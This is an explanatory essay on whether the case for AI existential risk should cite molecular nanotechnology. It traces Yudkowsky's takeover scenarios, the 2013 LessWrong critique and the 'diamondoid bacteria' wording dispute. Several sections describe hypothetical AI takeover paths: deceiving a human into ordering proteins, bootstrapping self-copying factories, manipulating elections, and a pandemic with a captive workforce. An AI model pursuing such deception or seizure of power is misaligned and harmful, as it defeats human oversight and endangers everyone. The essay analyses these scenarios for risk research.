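# Should the case for AI risk cite molecular nanotechnology? Speculative threat pathways and the credibility of AI safety research

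## How nanotechnology entered the argument about AI risk

Several well-known arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life include a specific method, most often molecular nanotechnology, a form of manufacturing that nobody has yet built. Whether this example helps the argument has been disputed since at least 2013, when a contributor who worked in materials science raised the issue in *For FAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

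The dispute belongs to a field that Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone call AI existential safety in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. The field's aim is to keep AI from posing risks at least comparable in severity to human extinction. People in the field use the word *superintelligence* for an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. An *unfriendly AI* is far more capable than humans and has goals that conflict with human survival. Most writers now use "misaligned superintelligence" instead of this older term. "Unfriendly" doesn't imply malice, since an AI with the goal of covering the Earth in solar panels would count as unfriendly if its plans left no room for the people living there.

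A *threat pathway* is a specific sequence of steps by which an AI could cause a catastrophe, such as breaking into nuclear command systems and launching the weapons. The claim that a superintelligence might kill everyone is not a threat pathway, because it doesn't include the steps.

### What molecular nanotechnology is

On a product label, "nanotechnology" usually means a material with structures about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, such as the mineral particles in some sunscreens or the carbon nanotubes in some sports equipment. Manufacturers make these materials in bulk, without controlling where individual molecules go.

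Molecular nanotechnology is the American engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for manufacturing with machines that place molecules in exact positions and can build copies of themselves. Its basic operation is *mechanosynthesis*, the making of chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. A mechanosynthetic machine would hold one reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on a growing part, whereas chemists today mix reagents and rely on random collisions. The parts would mostly consist of *diamondoid*, a word nanotechnology's proponents use loosely for any very stiff covalent solid. Chemists use it for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

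Enough of these machines working together would form what Anissimov and Mijic, in a popular series for the magazine GOOD, called a nanofactory or "everything machine", a system that can make all its own parts and almost any stable structure from the atoms it handles. They expected the earliest ones to work with perhaps only carbon and hydrogen, run on sunlight and natural gas, and make houses and medical equipment at a cost thousands of times lower than today's. Much of the idea's force comes from the machines' ability to copy themselves. If their number doubles once a day, one machine becomes about a billion in thirty days, unless energy or material runs out first.

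Living cells also copy themselves and build with molecules, which causes much confusion. A commenter under *For FAI* distinguished "hard" nanotechnology, the stiff, dry machinery that Drexler described, from "soft" nanotechnology, which borrows from biology and works with proteins in water. The AI scenarios start with the soft kind and end with the hard kind, so a reader can accept the first steps and still doubt the last one.

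### Nanotechnology and AI before 2008

Nanotechnology was discussed alongside AI from the start. Drexler introduced his proposal to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In the foreword, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky compared nanotechnology's likely effect on material life with the change from sticks and stones to metals and cements, and with the harnessing of electricity. He could find only two precedents for AI's effect on thought, which were language and writing. Drexler followed in 1992 with *Nanosystems*, a technical book on molecular machinery, manufacturing and computation that later writers on AI risk relied on for figures.

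The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented nanotechnology and AI as separate dangers, with neither yet described as a tool of the other. The abstract of his 2002 paper on human extinction, *Existential Risks*, gave "nanotech systems and machine intelligence" as examples of radically transforming technologies, which brought risks beyond familiar ones such as nuclear war.

In July 2008 Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and an informal questionnaire went round among the participants. It asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians:

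| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
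| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | n/a | n/a | 19% |

Survey respondents rated nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as the most likely causes of extinction, each five times as likely as nuclear war. They put the risk of extinction from a nanotechnology accident at a tenth of the risk from its deliberate use as a weapon.

These data are weak, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking them with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, and if some of these meant "zero", the medians are too high. They also did not say how many people replied. The respondents had chosen to attend a four-day conference on catastrophe. On its last morning, Yudkowsky spoke about AI, and Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix then spoke about molecular manufacturing.

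Still, the survey is good evidence of what this audience took seriously. In 2008, a speaker who mentioned nanotechnology to people who studied extinction was citing a danger that many of them already ranked at the top. The press also covered the two subjects together. The headline of *The End of Humanity*, Reason's dispatch from the conference, included the question "Nukes, Nanotech, or God-Like Artificial Intelligences?" But the survey had no question about an AI that builds nanotechnology.

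### The 2008 scenario

The scenario combining AI with nanotechnology got its standard form in 2008, in a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). When Yudkowsky announced the draft, he called it "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to link to it instead of an earlier text of his. Newcomers were therefore supposed to start with a text that included the nanotechnology scenario.

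Yudkowsky brought in nanotechnology to answer the objection that even a very fast-thinking AI would be limited in how dangerous it could be, because it would have to act through human hands and ordinary machinery, which are slow. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and he first argued that physics would allow a brain that computed a million times faster than ours. Such a mind would experience a subjective year every 31 seconds.

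Yudkowsky then asked the reader to imagine human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through arms that moved at microns per second. People in the box would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms. Molecules react on timescales far below a billionth of a second, and Drexler's 1992 book had analysed molecular manipulators that would perform more than a million operations each second. Yudkowsky called what the AI would seek "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the world at large scale and at roughly its own speed. Molecular nanotechnology suited this purpose because its operations are fast and atoms provide identical, precise parts for copying.

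The scenario itself is a chain of four claims:

- The AI learns to design proteins that do chosen jobs.
- It orders biological parts made to its designs, with the help of a person it has paid or deceived.
- The parts form a crude first factory that accepts instructions.
- That factory builds a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky guessed that the whole chain would take about a week from the moment the AI could do the first step. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience that week as about 19,500 years. He wrote that an unfriendly AI that completed the chain would not need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, to suit its goals.

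He claimed very little for this story in the text. He introduced it as "one imaginable fast pathway", said there might be other ways to get fast manipulators, and listed a few before conceding, "I do not know. I am not that smart." He had also opened the discussion by warning against his own method. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a bare one, although each added detail can only lower the chance that the whole story is true. Writers on AI risk call such an addition a *burdensome detail*.

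Yudkowsky labelled the 2008 scenario as an example, and added that an AI that found one path blocked would choose another. His larger argument is therefore *disjunctive*, meaning that only one of several routes has to work, whereas the example is *conjunctive*, meaning that every step in it has to work. A newcomer who read quickly could easily mistake the example for the whole argument, and conclude that the danger depended on the mail-order proteins.

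Elsewhere in the chapter he argued without specifying a pathway. He compared humans facing a superintelligence to a wolf that cannot understand a gun, and admitted that the comparison does not lend itself to detailed stories. He advised designers to assume that the AI has absolute power, because a design that would hurt people under that assumption is a bad design anyway.

In 2008 Yudkowsky also worried that nanotechnology would arrive before AI, a concern that has since dropped out of view. Molecular machinery would make extremely powerful computers, which would let somebody build an AI by brute force, without understanding it well enough to make it safe. He imagined a responsible international consortium that controlled every physical danger of nanotechnology but still lost the world to an AI that somebody ran on its computers. He therefore preferred that a safe AI come first, since it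 could then help people manage nanotechnology. This concern gave readers a reason to think about nanotechnology even if they doubted that an AI would invent it.

### From an example to a minimum

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to many more readers, retold the 2008 scenario, crediting it to Yudkowsky and still presenting it as just one possible way for an AI to take over. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's page on the book's chapter about "cognitive superpowers", listed concrete AI paths to influence over world affairs as a topic for further research, so at least some close readers thought the question needed more work.

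The scenario's status changed in Yudkowsky's next major statement. On 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) posted *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In the second item, he asserts that a sufficiently powerful AI with a reasonable channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult" to reach overwhelming capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure, and he uses nanotechnology as the illustration.

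The 2022 scenario follows nearly the same steps as the 2008 one. The AI designs proteins, orders them, and gets an unwitting human to help; the proteins make a first factory, and that factory makes the real machinery. The 2008 scenario stopped once the AI had molecular nanotechnology, but in the 2022 version the machinery goes on to produce "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying devices that spread through the air, enter human bodies unnoticed and kill everybody at the same moment.

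In this version, Yudkowsky called nanotechnology the "concrete example" he usually uses and the whole story his "lower-bound model" of how such an AI would kill everyone. A *lower-bound claim* is a claim that a superintelligence could do at least this much, and its author expects the actual method to be cleverer. Neither label makes the story a prediction, but it is easy to read as one because he tells it in the present tense and mostly without the "perhaps" and "imaginably" of 2008.

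A minimum also commits its author to more than an example does. If one example turns out to be impossible, another can replace it, while a lower bound has to be physically achievable or it is no bound at all. Yudkowsky accepted that commitment. He wrote that "pretty detailed analysis" had established what "definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds" for nanotechnology. He did not name the analysis at that point; presumably he meant Drexler's. He also claimed a partial vindication. Critics of the early version had doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and one heard less of that, he remarked, since AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. (The scenario needs the reverse skill as well, designing a protein to do a given job.)

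*AGI Ruin* also relies on nanotechnology in passages that critics of the killing scenario tend to overlook. Yudkowsky argues that whoever first controls a powerful AI must use it for some drastic act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is using nanomachines to find and destroy all the world's GPUs (the chips on which AI runs). He does not advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need. He also uses "build nanotechnology" as an example of a task too expensive to learn through a million failed attempts in training. Removing nanotechnology from the essay would therefore mean rewriting these passages as well as cutting the diamondoid bacteria. But the essay also lists routes to catastrophe that need no nanotechnology, including an AI that hacks enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that treats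 humans as machinery it can manipulate.

The mildest version of the argument reached the most people. In an article that TIME published on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky noted that laboratories will make proteins from emailed DNA sequences. He said that an AI with only an online connection could use these laboratories to make artificial organisms, or could go directly to "postbiological molecular manufacturing". He presented both as things an AI could do. His prediction came in the next paragraph and mentioned no method. He expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions. The article stated this forecast without softening it, but gave the pathway a single sentence and did not label it an "example" or a "lower bound".

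More recently the argument has moved towards biology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), concedes that microscopic self-copying factories may be hard to believe in, but answers that they already exist. Algae are a micron wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, can assemble any protein for which they have instructions. This example is much easier to defend than diamondoid bacteria because anyone can observe algae. But it supports the soft kind of nanotechnology, and chemists would have to judge how far it also supports the hard kind.

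### The question and four answers to it

The 2013 post "For FAI: Is 'Molecular Nanotechnology' putting our best foot forward?" (FAI is friendly AI) came from someone who shared the concern about AI risk and was "fully convinced" that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth. *For FAI* questioned the choice of example. It asked whether nanotechnology was a burdensome detail, and whether listeners who rejected that claim would trust a speaker's other claims less. Its author reported feeling nervous about showing the literature to colleagues. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky had only ever meant that an AI would invent some powerful technology or find a new use for an old one, and that nanotechnology was one instance among a dozen.

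People have since taken four positions on the question. Those who side with the 2013 post would leave nanotechnology out, because they think the case for AI risk stands without it and the example repels the scientists it is most important to persuade. Others would keep citing it as a lower bound on how badly humans could lose to a superintelligence. Some would name no pathway, since nobody can foresee the moves of a far more capable opponent and the general argument does not depend on guessing them. Others would name only pathways that researchers can test now, such as cyberattacks by existing AI systems, so that doubtful listeners can ask to see the results.

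## The case for leaving nanotechnology out

*For FAI* was posted by leplen, who was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science in 2013. It argues that molecular nanotechnology is less probable than superhuman AI, that citing it makes the scientists the field wants to recruit suspicious, and that the case for AI risk works without it. If all of this is right, citing nanotechnology loses trust without strengthening the case.

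### The argument, premise by premise

leplen could think of all sorts of objections to programmable machines that copy themselves, and very few to human-level or superhuman AI. Some of the objections came from the day job. Moving individual atoms around takes a lot of energy, and the equation that governs electrons gets much harder to solve with every extra particle. leplen compared the task to making a chosen Lego structure by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. The walls of the bin stood for the clumsy tools that chemists have, and the blindfold for the difficulty of measuring a reaction without disturbing it. Commenters replied that this described ordinary chemical synthesis well and Drexler's proposal badly, since his machines would grip each brick.

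An AI scenario that relies on nanotechnology only needs it to be likely once a superintelligence exists, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at developing it than people are. leplen allowed for this but still had doubts, because greater intelligence doesn't help if the obstacle is physical.

leplen was confident only that molecular nanotechnology was controversial among scientists. It did not come up in materials science seminars or win grants, and researchers would not put it in a paper. This suggests that the field ignored the idea, not that it examined the idea and found it wrong. Another commenter under *For FAI* thought that people with experience in chemistry very commonly find the idea preposterous. Even a chemist who trusted Drexler's calculations that the finished structures would be stable would doubt that anyone could assemble them. The commenter wrote that when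 such people meet a community that talks casually about an AI ordering enzymes by mail and soon commanding a nanobot army, they have reason to suspect crackpots.

leplen expected a smarter-than-human AI to be able to take control without nanotechnology, by manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing enemies. One commenter called this view "human-parochial", arguing that manipulation looks easy to us and engineering looks hard because human minds specialise in handling other humans, and that an AI might find the reverse. leplen answered that people control fairly large resources, and that gaining access to these may be a young AI's easiest route to power, whatever its final goals. Another commenter added that an AI has to deal with humans anyway as long as they can switch it off.

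This premise supports a claim about control, but *AGI Ruin* makes the stronger claim that everybody dies. An AI that rules through elections and allies still needs people to run the power stations. Anyone who argues that loss of control leads to sudden extinction has to explain how the AI would keep its computers running afterwards, and Yudkowsky's explanation is nanotechnology.

leplen's own conclusion was milder than the position that has grown out of the post. In the comments, leplen denied wanting nanotechnology taken out or never used again, and asked Yudkowsky to treat the post as weak evidence against this particular example. leplen also conceded that the example might work very well on people who already believed in nanotechnology, and that this gain might be worth the loss elsewhere.

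### How one claim can lower trust in another

leplen's complaint was that an unexplained claim about nanotechnology puts the speaker among "people on the internet who have their own ideas about physics". A listener who makes that judgement will then discount what the speaker says about AI, even though the two subjects are separate.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can be a reasonable thing to do. Suppose a listener gives a speaker a 50% chance of being reliable. She thinks that 10% of reliable speakers would tell her that an AI could build nanobots, and that 40% of unreliable speakers would. She then hears the speaker make the claim. Her new estimate is the share of such claims that come from reliable speakers:

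(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.20

Her trust in the speaker falls from 50% to 20%. Suppose she thinks a reliable speaker's warning about AI has a 60% chance of being right, and an unreliable speaker's a 10% chance. Before the speaker mentioned nanobots, she gave the warning a 35% chance of being right. Afterwards she gives it 20%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

A listener who already accepts Drexler's physics expects reliable and unreliable speakers to mention nanotechnology equally often, so hearing about it leaves his trust at 50%. A listener who starts with more trust also loses less of it. If he is 90% sure of the speaker and shares the first listener's estimates, that 10% of reliable speakers and 40% of unreliable ones mention nanotechnology, he ends at 69%. leplen's testimony in *For FAI* fits this. They had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series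 of essays on reasoning, before they encountered the step from smart computers to nanobots. Had they encountered that step first, leplen wrote, they would almost immediately have dismissed the whole movement as "soft science fiction", and it would have been very hard to get them to look again.

How much credibility a speaker loses by citing nanotechnology depends on what else the listener has heard. One commenter said that people on LessWrong took nanotechnology for granted as part of a package with cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), parallel quantum worlds and Dyson spheres (structures that surround a star to collect its energy). A listener who already knows that a speaker believes in the rest of the package learns little more about the speaker from a mention of nanobots. Cutting nanobots from the argument would therefore help most with audiences new to the speaker.

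### "Diamondoid bacteria" and "covalently bonded" bacteria

In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale searched for "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase Yudkowsky uses in *AGI Ruin*. Google Scholar had no matches. An ordinary search found a handful of pages, all by Yudkowsky or quoting him, and the earliest was a Twitter post from September 2021. The scenario the phrase describes was already at least a decade old.

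The physicist thought that inventing the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" had been very unwise. It sounds technical enough for a reader to assume that nanotechnology experts use it. A reader who searches for it and finds nothing will naturally conclude that the writer makes things up. Both words are also open to correction. Nanotechnology's proponents define "diamondoid" so loosely that it includes sapphire, which is aluminium oxide and contains no carbon. The physicist had done some research on aluminium oxide and had never heard anyone call it diamondoid. The imagined machines probably would not be bacteria, since bacteria are single cells that reproduce by dividing. Diamondoid mechanosynthesis is a real and related research topic, but a reader who searched for "diamondoid bacteria" would not easily find it.

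Yudkowsky replied that he broadly agreed and had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria. He explained that the word "diamondoid" made people panic because nobody yet knows how to build a diamond lattice by mechanosynthesis. The physicist thought the new phrase was significantly worse. Covalent bonds, in which two atoms share electrons, are the most common bonds in organic chemistry and are found throughout every living bacterium, so the phrase does not distinguish the imagined machine from an ordinary bacterium. Searching for the phrase would not help a curious reader either.

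A few weeks later the physicist published a longer criticism that quoted from more than fifteen years of Yudkowsky's writing and speaking. The dispute concerns how proteins hold together. Strong covalent bonds join amino acids into a chain, which then folds into a shape held in place mostly by weaker forces. Breaking a covalent bond typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole. Breaking a hydrogen bond takes about 10, and the van der Waals forces between neighbouring atoms are weaker still. Yudkowsky had compared the weak forces to static cling. In one comment he wrote, incorrectly if taken literally, that human technology had worked out how to use covalent bonds while biology "sticks to" ionic bonds and to proteins held together by van der Waals forces.

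Yudkowsky answered that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, as with steel beams held together by Scotch tape, and that a machine with strong bonds throughout could be tougher than any cell. He also said that a general audience needs a simple picture first, because many people assume that living things are soft for some mystical reason. The physicist was objecting to the false wording, and had already granted that such machines would be physically stronger if anyone could make them.

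Readers with relevant training disagreed about the phrase. A computational protein engineer had understood Yudkowsky's meaning at once, and thought his picture of proteins as folded spaghetti was factually wrong but a good analogy. An organic chemist broadly agreed with the physicist, but pointed out that counting bonds is a poor measure of strength, since many weak bonds acting together can hold longer than one strong one. Not all specialists take the phrase as a sign of ignorance, which matters a great deal in judging how much trust it loses.

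The physicist also worried more broadly that errors like this act as a "gullibility filter", driving away people who know some chemistry or who check what they read, and keeping people who accept anything that sounds scientific. If that is right, audience size would be a poor measure of the damage, because the movement would be losing the people best able to correct its mistakes. The physicist gave no figures on who had left.

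Most of these problems are easy to fix. The physicist drafted a two-sentence replacement, which said that weak forces help to hold proteins in shape, whereas Drexler's machines could consist of dense crystals with strong bonds throughout. Another participant asked whether Yudkowsky could simply say "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing". The physicist much preferred that, since it stated Yudkowsky's belief accurately and used no misleading scientific terms. A speaker could adopt either wording and still cite nanotechnology, so the two original phrases are much better evidence against inventing terms than against using the example.

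### Testimony that the example put people off

Other people have reacted badly to the same image. Émile Torres, a harsh critic of effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work), described "diamondoid bacteria" as "patently ridiculous" and gave it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed it with whirling knives and paper-clips among the images that had made AI risk feel unreal to him. A LessWrong commenter reported seeing several social media posts by AI sceptics for whom Yudkowsky's "crazy leaps of faith about nanotech" were a key reason to reject the whole argument.

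This testimony is thin evidence. Torres was already hostile, and hostile readers pick the easiest target, so without the bacteria Torres would probably have picked something else. Carlsmith felt the unreality but still took the risk seriously, as did leplen. The report about the sceptics is second-hand, includes no count, and relies on the reasons people give for their opinions, which may not be what produced them. None of these people compared similar listeners who heard the argument with and without nanotechnology, as an experiment would.

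The closest thing to a comparison came from someone who had tried replacing nanotechnology with another scenario in conversation. In it, the AI releases a pandemic and controls the only medicine that holds the disease off. It uses the medicine to keep a small workforce alive to maintain its hardware while everyone else dies. Fewer than ten people had heard this version, and the person telling it was the one who judged their reactions. They seemed to find it more convincing and "less sci-fi" than nanotechnology.

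Yudkowsky did not accept a plain pandemic as a replacement, because an AI needs its own manufacturing before it can safely kill the people who keep its computers on. The captive workforce answers this objection but adds several steps. He also feared that listeners would plan how to beat the pandemic, as in a film, and miss that the scenario was only a minimum. The person who had tried the substitute thought that fewer people made this mistake than rejected any scenario that hinted at Drexler's ideas.

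In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar complaint about language in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, using "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 and 2026 enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

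The passage supports only leplen's general worry, since it does not mention nanotechnology. Amodei gave no evidence there that language caused the backlash, and as a company's chief executive he has his own reasons to prefer moderate critics. He opened the essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, so he isn't against science fiction as such. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur.

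Amodei is more useful to leplen's case as an example. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and argued that AI systems with comparable abilities would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. He answered the objection that such systems would have no bodies by pointing to machines that readers have already seen. He said the systems could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, or speed up the building of new ones.

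### Replies from the 2013 thread

Yudkowsky first replied to leplen by naming *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, as the standard reference. He said that the book had lots of physics in it and that people had already had this discussion. leplen answered that Yudkowsky might consider the point settled while his audience did not.

Several commenters under *For FAI* thought leplen was avoiding the physics, which the post had accused others of doing. In their view, when somebody cited a physics book, *Nanosystems*, leplen changed the subject to the audience. One said this set off his own crackpot alarm. leplen admitted to not having read the book in the three days since posting, and offered to work through it.

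Yudkowsky then objected that the criticism had shifted. In his account, somebody says that a claim is unsupported, hears that it has massive support, and replies that the claim is bad publicity anyway. He was willing to consider the point about publicity, but he wanted the claim of no support retracted before that. He had some grounds for this, because the post mixed doubts about the physics with a question about presentation. But leplen did not regard Drexler's work as massive support, and had said from the start that the technology might turn out to be real.

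leplen also had an example of how a true claim can lose readers. The Hohenberg–Kohn theorems imply that one can find the lowest energy of a system of atoms exactly without knowing the wave functions of its electrons. The theorems were already about fifty years old when leplen cited them. A reader who meets the statement with no citation can't easily check it, however, and may give up. So part of the remedy is to supply the reference and the intermediate steps, which Yudkowsky's short scenarios did not do.

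One commenter, who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology between about 1997 and 2003, believed that Drexler had the physics right but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build the machines went well beyond Drexler's. On this view, citing Drexler's *Nanosystems* would support the claim that the machines are possible, but not the one-week schedule in the 2008 scenario.

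Others defended the example as a way to teach people who think a computer can't do anything without human help. When someone warned that a speaker whose bad argument gets refuted loses all credibility, a defender replied that nobody could refute this one. A critic could at most point out that nanotechnology might be impossible, the defender argued, and the speaker could then fall back on the general argument about superintelligence. But in the trust calculation, the listener can lose trust in the speaker without refuting anything. She only has to think that unreliable people make such claims more often than reliable people do.

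The most careful reply came from a commenter who thought that everybody was mixing up two activities. One is advocacy, where the aim is to get people to support the right policy. The other is truth-seeking, where the aim is to find out how the world works. The commenter crossed these with whether leplen was right to dismiss nanotechnology, which gives four cases:

| | leplen is right about nanotechnology | leplen is wrong about nanotechnology |
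|---|---|---|
| **Advocacy** | Drop the example. This is the case that leplen argued. | Dropping it is harmless if the same precautions work either way, and harmful if nanotechnology calls for different ones. |
| **Truth-seeking** | Show the community where *Nanosystems* goes wrong. A colleague's embarrassment is not evidence. | The community risks dropping a true belief because it is unpopular. |

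The commenter complained that leplen had offered an argument from the top left box to people who were mostly working in the bottom row. A report that materials scientists roll their eyes helps in deciding what to put in a talk, but it is very little help to someone who has read *Nanosystems*, knows some chemistry, and wants to know what is wrong with the book.

leplen accepted the distinction in substance, insisting that the title had asked whether nanotechnology was a good way to talk about AI, and regretting that the thread had turned into an argument about whether it was true. But the two can't be kept entirely apart. Whether a speaker should leave something out depends partly on whether it is true and how much it matters.

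### If the technology is feasible

Even if molecular nanotechnology can work, the trust argument holds in the short run, because the listener's reaction depends on what she believes about the people who make such claims. Until chemists accept the technology, a speaker who cites it loses the same amount of trust whether or not it is possible. If chemists later accept it, the early speakers gain trust. Yudkowsky already claims a small gain of this kind from AlphaFold 2's success with protein folding.

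The claim that the example adds nothing is less secure, and it depends more on how fast the machines could be developed than on whether they are feasible. If a superintelligence would need ten years of laboratory work to build them, it would probably find some other way to take power first. The listener would then lose almost nothing from leaving nanotechnology out, and leplen's advice would stand.

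The advice to leave nanotechnology out fails if an AI using it would need only a week to take over. A listener who has heard only about rigged elections and hijacked robots will picture an opponent that depends on human helpers and leaves time for a response. She may sensibly conclude that governments could notice the takeover and switch the computers off. That plan would be useless against a one-week takeover, and a speaker who believed that scenario but didn't mention it would have let her rely on the plan.

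Leaving nanotechnology out can also hurt the credibility of anyone who has already published on it. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenarios are easy to find. A chemist who liked a version of his argument without them and later came across them might wonder why Yudkowsky had left them out.

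## The case for citing nanotechnology

Defenders of the example also worry about what listeners will conclude from a scenario that leaves it out. They give four main reasons for citing nanotechnology. It sets a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, and it would let an AI survive without the people who run its computers. It is also a reply to people who think software can't do much without hands. Finally, some authors actually expect an AI to build nanotechnology or something better, and should therefore say so.

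### The lower-bound claim

leplen suspected that nanotechnology was a burdensome detail. A commenter under *For FAI* replied that writers on AI usually cite it as a lower bound, so the claim is only as burdensome as the claim that nanotechnology or "some other similarly powerful technologies" are possible.

The logic holds. A prediction that an AI will kill people with nanobots comes true only if nanobots are possible and the AI chooses to use them. The lower-bound claim, that the AI will find something at least as powerful as nanobots, comes true if it builds them or anything better. The lower-bound claim is therefore at least as probable as the prediction, and much more probable if there are many alternatives.

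In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares derive the minimum from living cells, because anything a cell does must be physically possible. Their precedent is a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and calculated that the contents of every book ever written would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust. He knew that 100 atoms would be enough because DNA uses only about 50 per bit.

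The precedent is much better evidence about what is possible than about when it will arrive. After more than sixty years of work by a very rich industry, the storage element in a 2-terabyte memory card is still nearly five times as wide as Feynman's cube and holds a fifty-seventh as much data, by Yudkowsky and Soares's own figures. They concede that physical possibility doesn't prove that engineers will succeed, but they expect much faster progress once AIs do the research.

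Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that cells are far from the physical limits. Natural selection has to work through small changes, nearly all of which must be useful by themselves. Suppose a valuable structure needs five genes and a tenth of the population carries each one. Only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so selection can almost never favour the combination. An engineer can make all five changes at once. They point to the freely rotating wheel, which seems to have evolved only three times, always at the molecular scale.

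To show how far technology might surpass biology, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell by Robert Freitas, who wrote *Nanomedicine*. The cell is a diamond or sapphire pressure vessel one micron wide. Freitas calculated that it would withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but set its working pressure at only 1,000 for safety. Even at that pressure, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real red blood cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for roughly four hours. Nobody knows how to make one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this design may well not work, but think another could still outperform blood by a factor of hundreds.

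*Nanosystems* supports a higher minimum estimate of what nanotechnology could do than biology does. Drexler deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. He considered computers made of sliding diamond rods, for example, because in 1992 these were easier to analyse than electronic ones at that scale. His rough sketch of a manipulator arm would have needed millions of atoms, and a later atom-by-atom design for a similar machine needed 2,596, but neither has been built.

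Cautious assumptions don't always produce a lower bound. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a calculation by Freitas that solar-powered replicators could consume all life on Earth in under three days. In a footnote, they explain that Freitas borrowed Drexler's cautious assumption that a single hit of radiation would disable a machine, so he gave his replicators heavy shielding. Some of his other numbers erred in the opposite direction. They say the result is a middling estimate and the true limit could be three hours or thirty days.

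All of this is about what the machines could do once they exist. Whether an early superintelligence could build them is a separate question, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer only a "best guess" that it could. They think the work would be mostly thinking, with a fairly short period of experiments. A listener could accept every calculation in *Nanosystems* and still reject this guess, and she would then reject the lower-bound claim too.

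The claim that an AI could do at least as well as nanobots also helps a speaker only if listeners accept that nanobots are possible. A chemist who thinks they are impossible will not learn much from it. The speaker can fall back on claiming that some other technology would be as powerful, but then has to make that plausible without the example of nanobots.

One commenter under *For FAI* took this retreat very far, imagining an AI that builds subatomic machinery by writing the right pattern to a hard drive. The commenter gave this idea almost no chance, but thought there was a decent chance that at least one of thousands of other equally absurd-sounding ideas would work. leplen compared this to a financial adviser who points out at every meeting that the client might win the lottery. The comparison is fair unless someone can estimate the individual chances. A thousand ideas with a one-in-a-million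 chance each have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including one that works.

The "lower bound" label is also easy to leave out. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an article by the physicist who objected to the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", opens by summarising the view as "The AI will invent molecular nanotechnology, and then kill us all". The next sentence correctly calls this Yudkowsky's lower-bound scenario. A critic who had read the label still presented the scenario as a forecast of the AI's method, so casual listeners will probably do the same.

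### Who would keep the computers running

In the discussion of "covalently bonded" bacteria, a commenter suggested that Yudkowsky talk about engineered pandemics instead, perhaps ten a month. Yudkowsky refused, arguing that an AI needs its own manufacturing before it can safely kill the people who run its computers. His reason is also an argument for citing nanotechnology.

An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would therefore need to be able to manufacture things as well as kill people, and self-copying machines would let it do both. The machines that Drexler analysed could double in number every hour, taking their energy from sunlight and their material from the air. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the machines could then join up to build objects as large as power stations. They could also make lethal toxins, or destroy the biosphere as a side effect of gathering material.

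The infrastructure argument requires a factory that copies itself, but the factory doesn't have to be made of diamond. Yudkowsky's example in the discussion was algae that an AI had altered to build computing hardware. He allowed that it might be possible, and even preferable, to make the argument without going beyond biology. So a speaker could make it and mention only soft nanotechnology.

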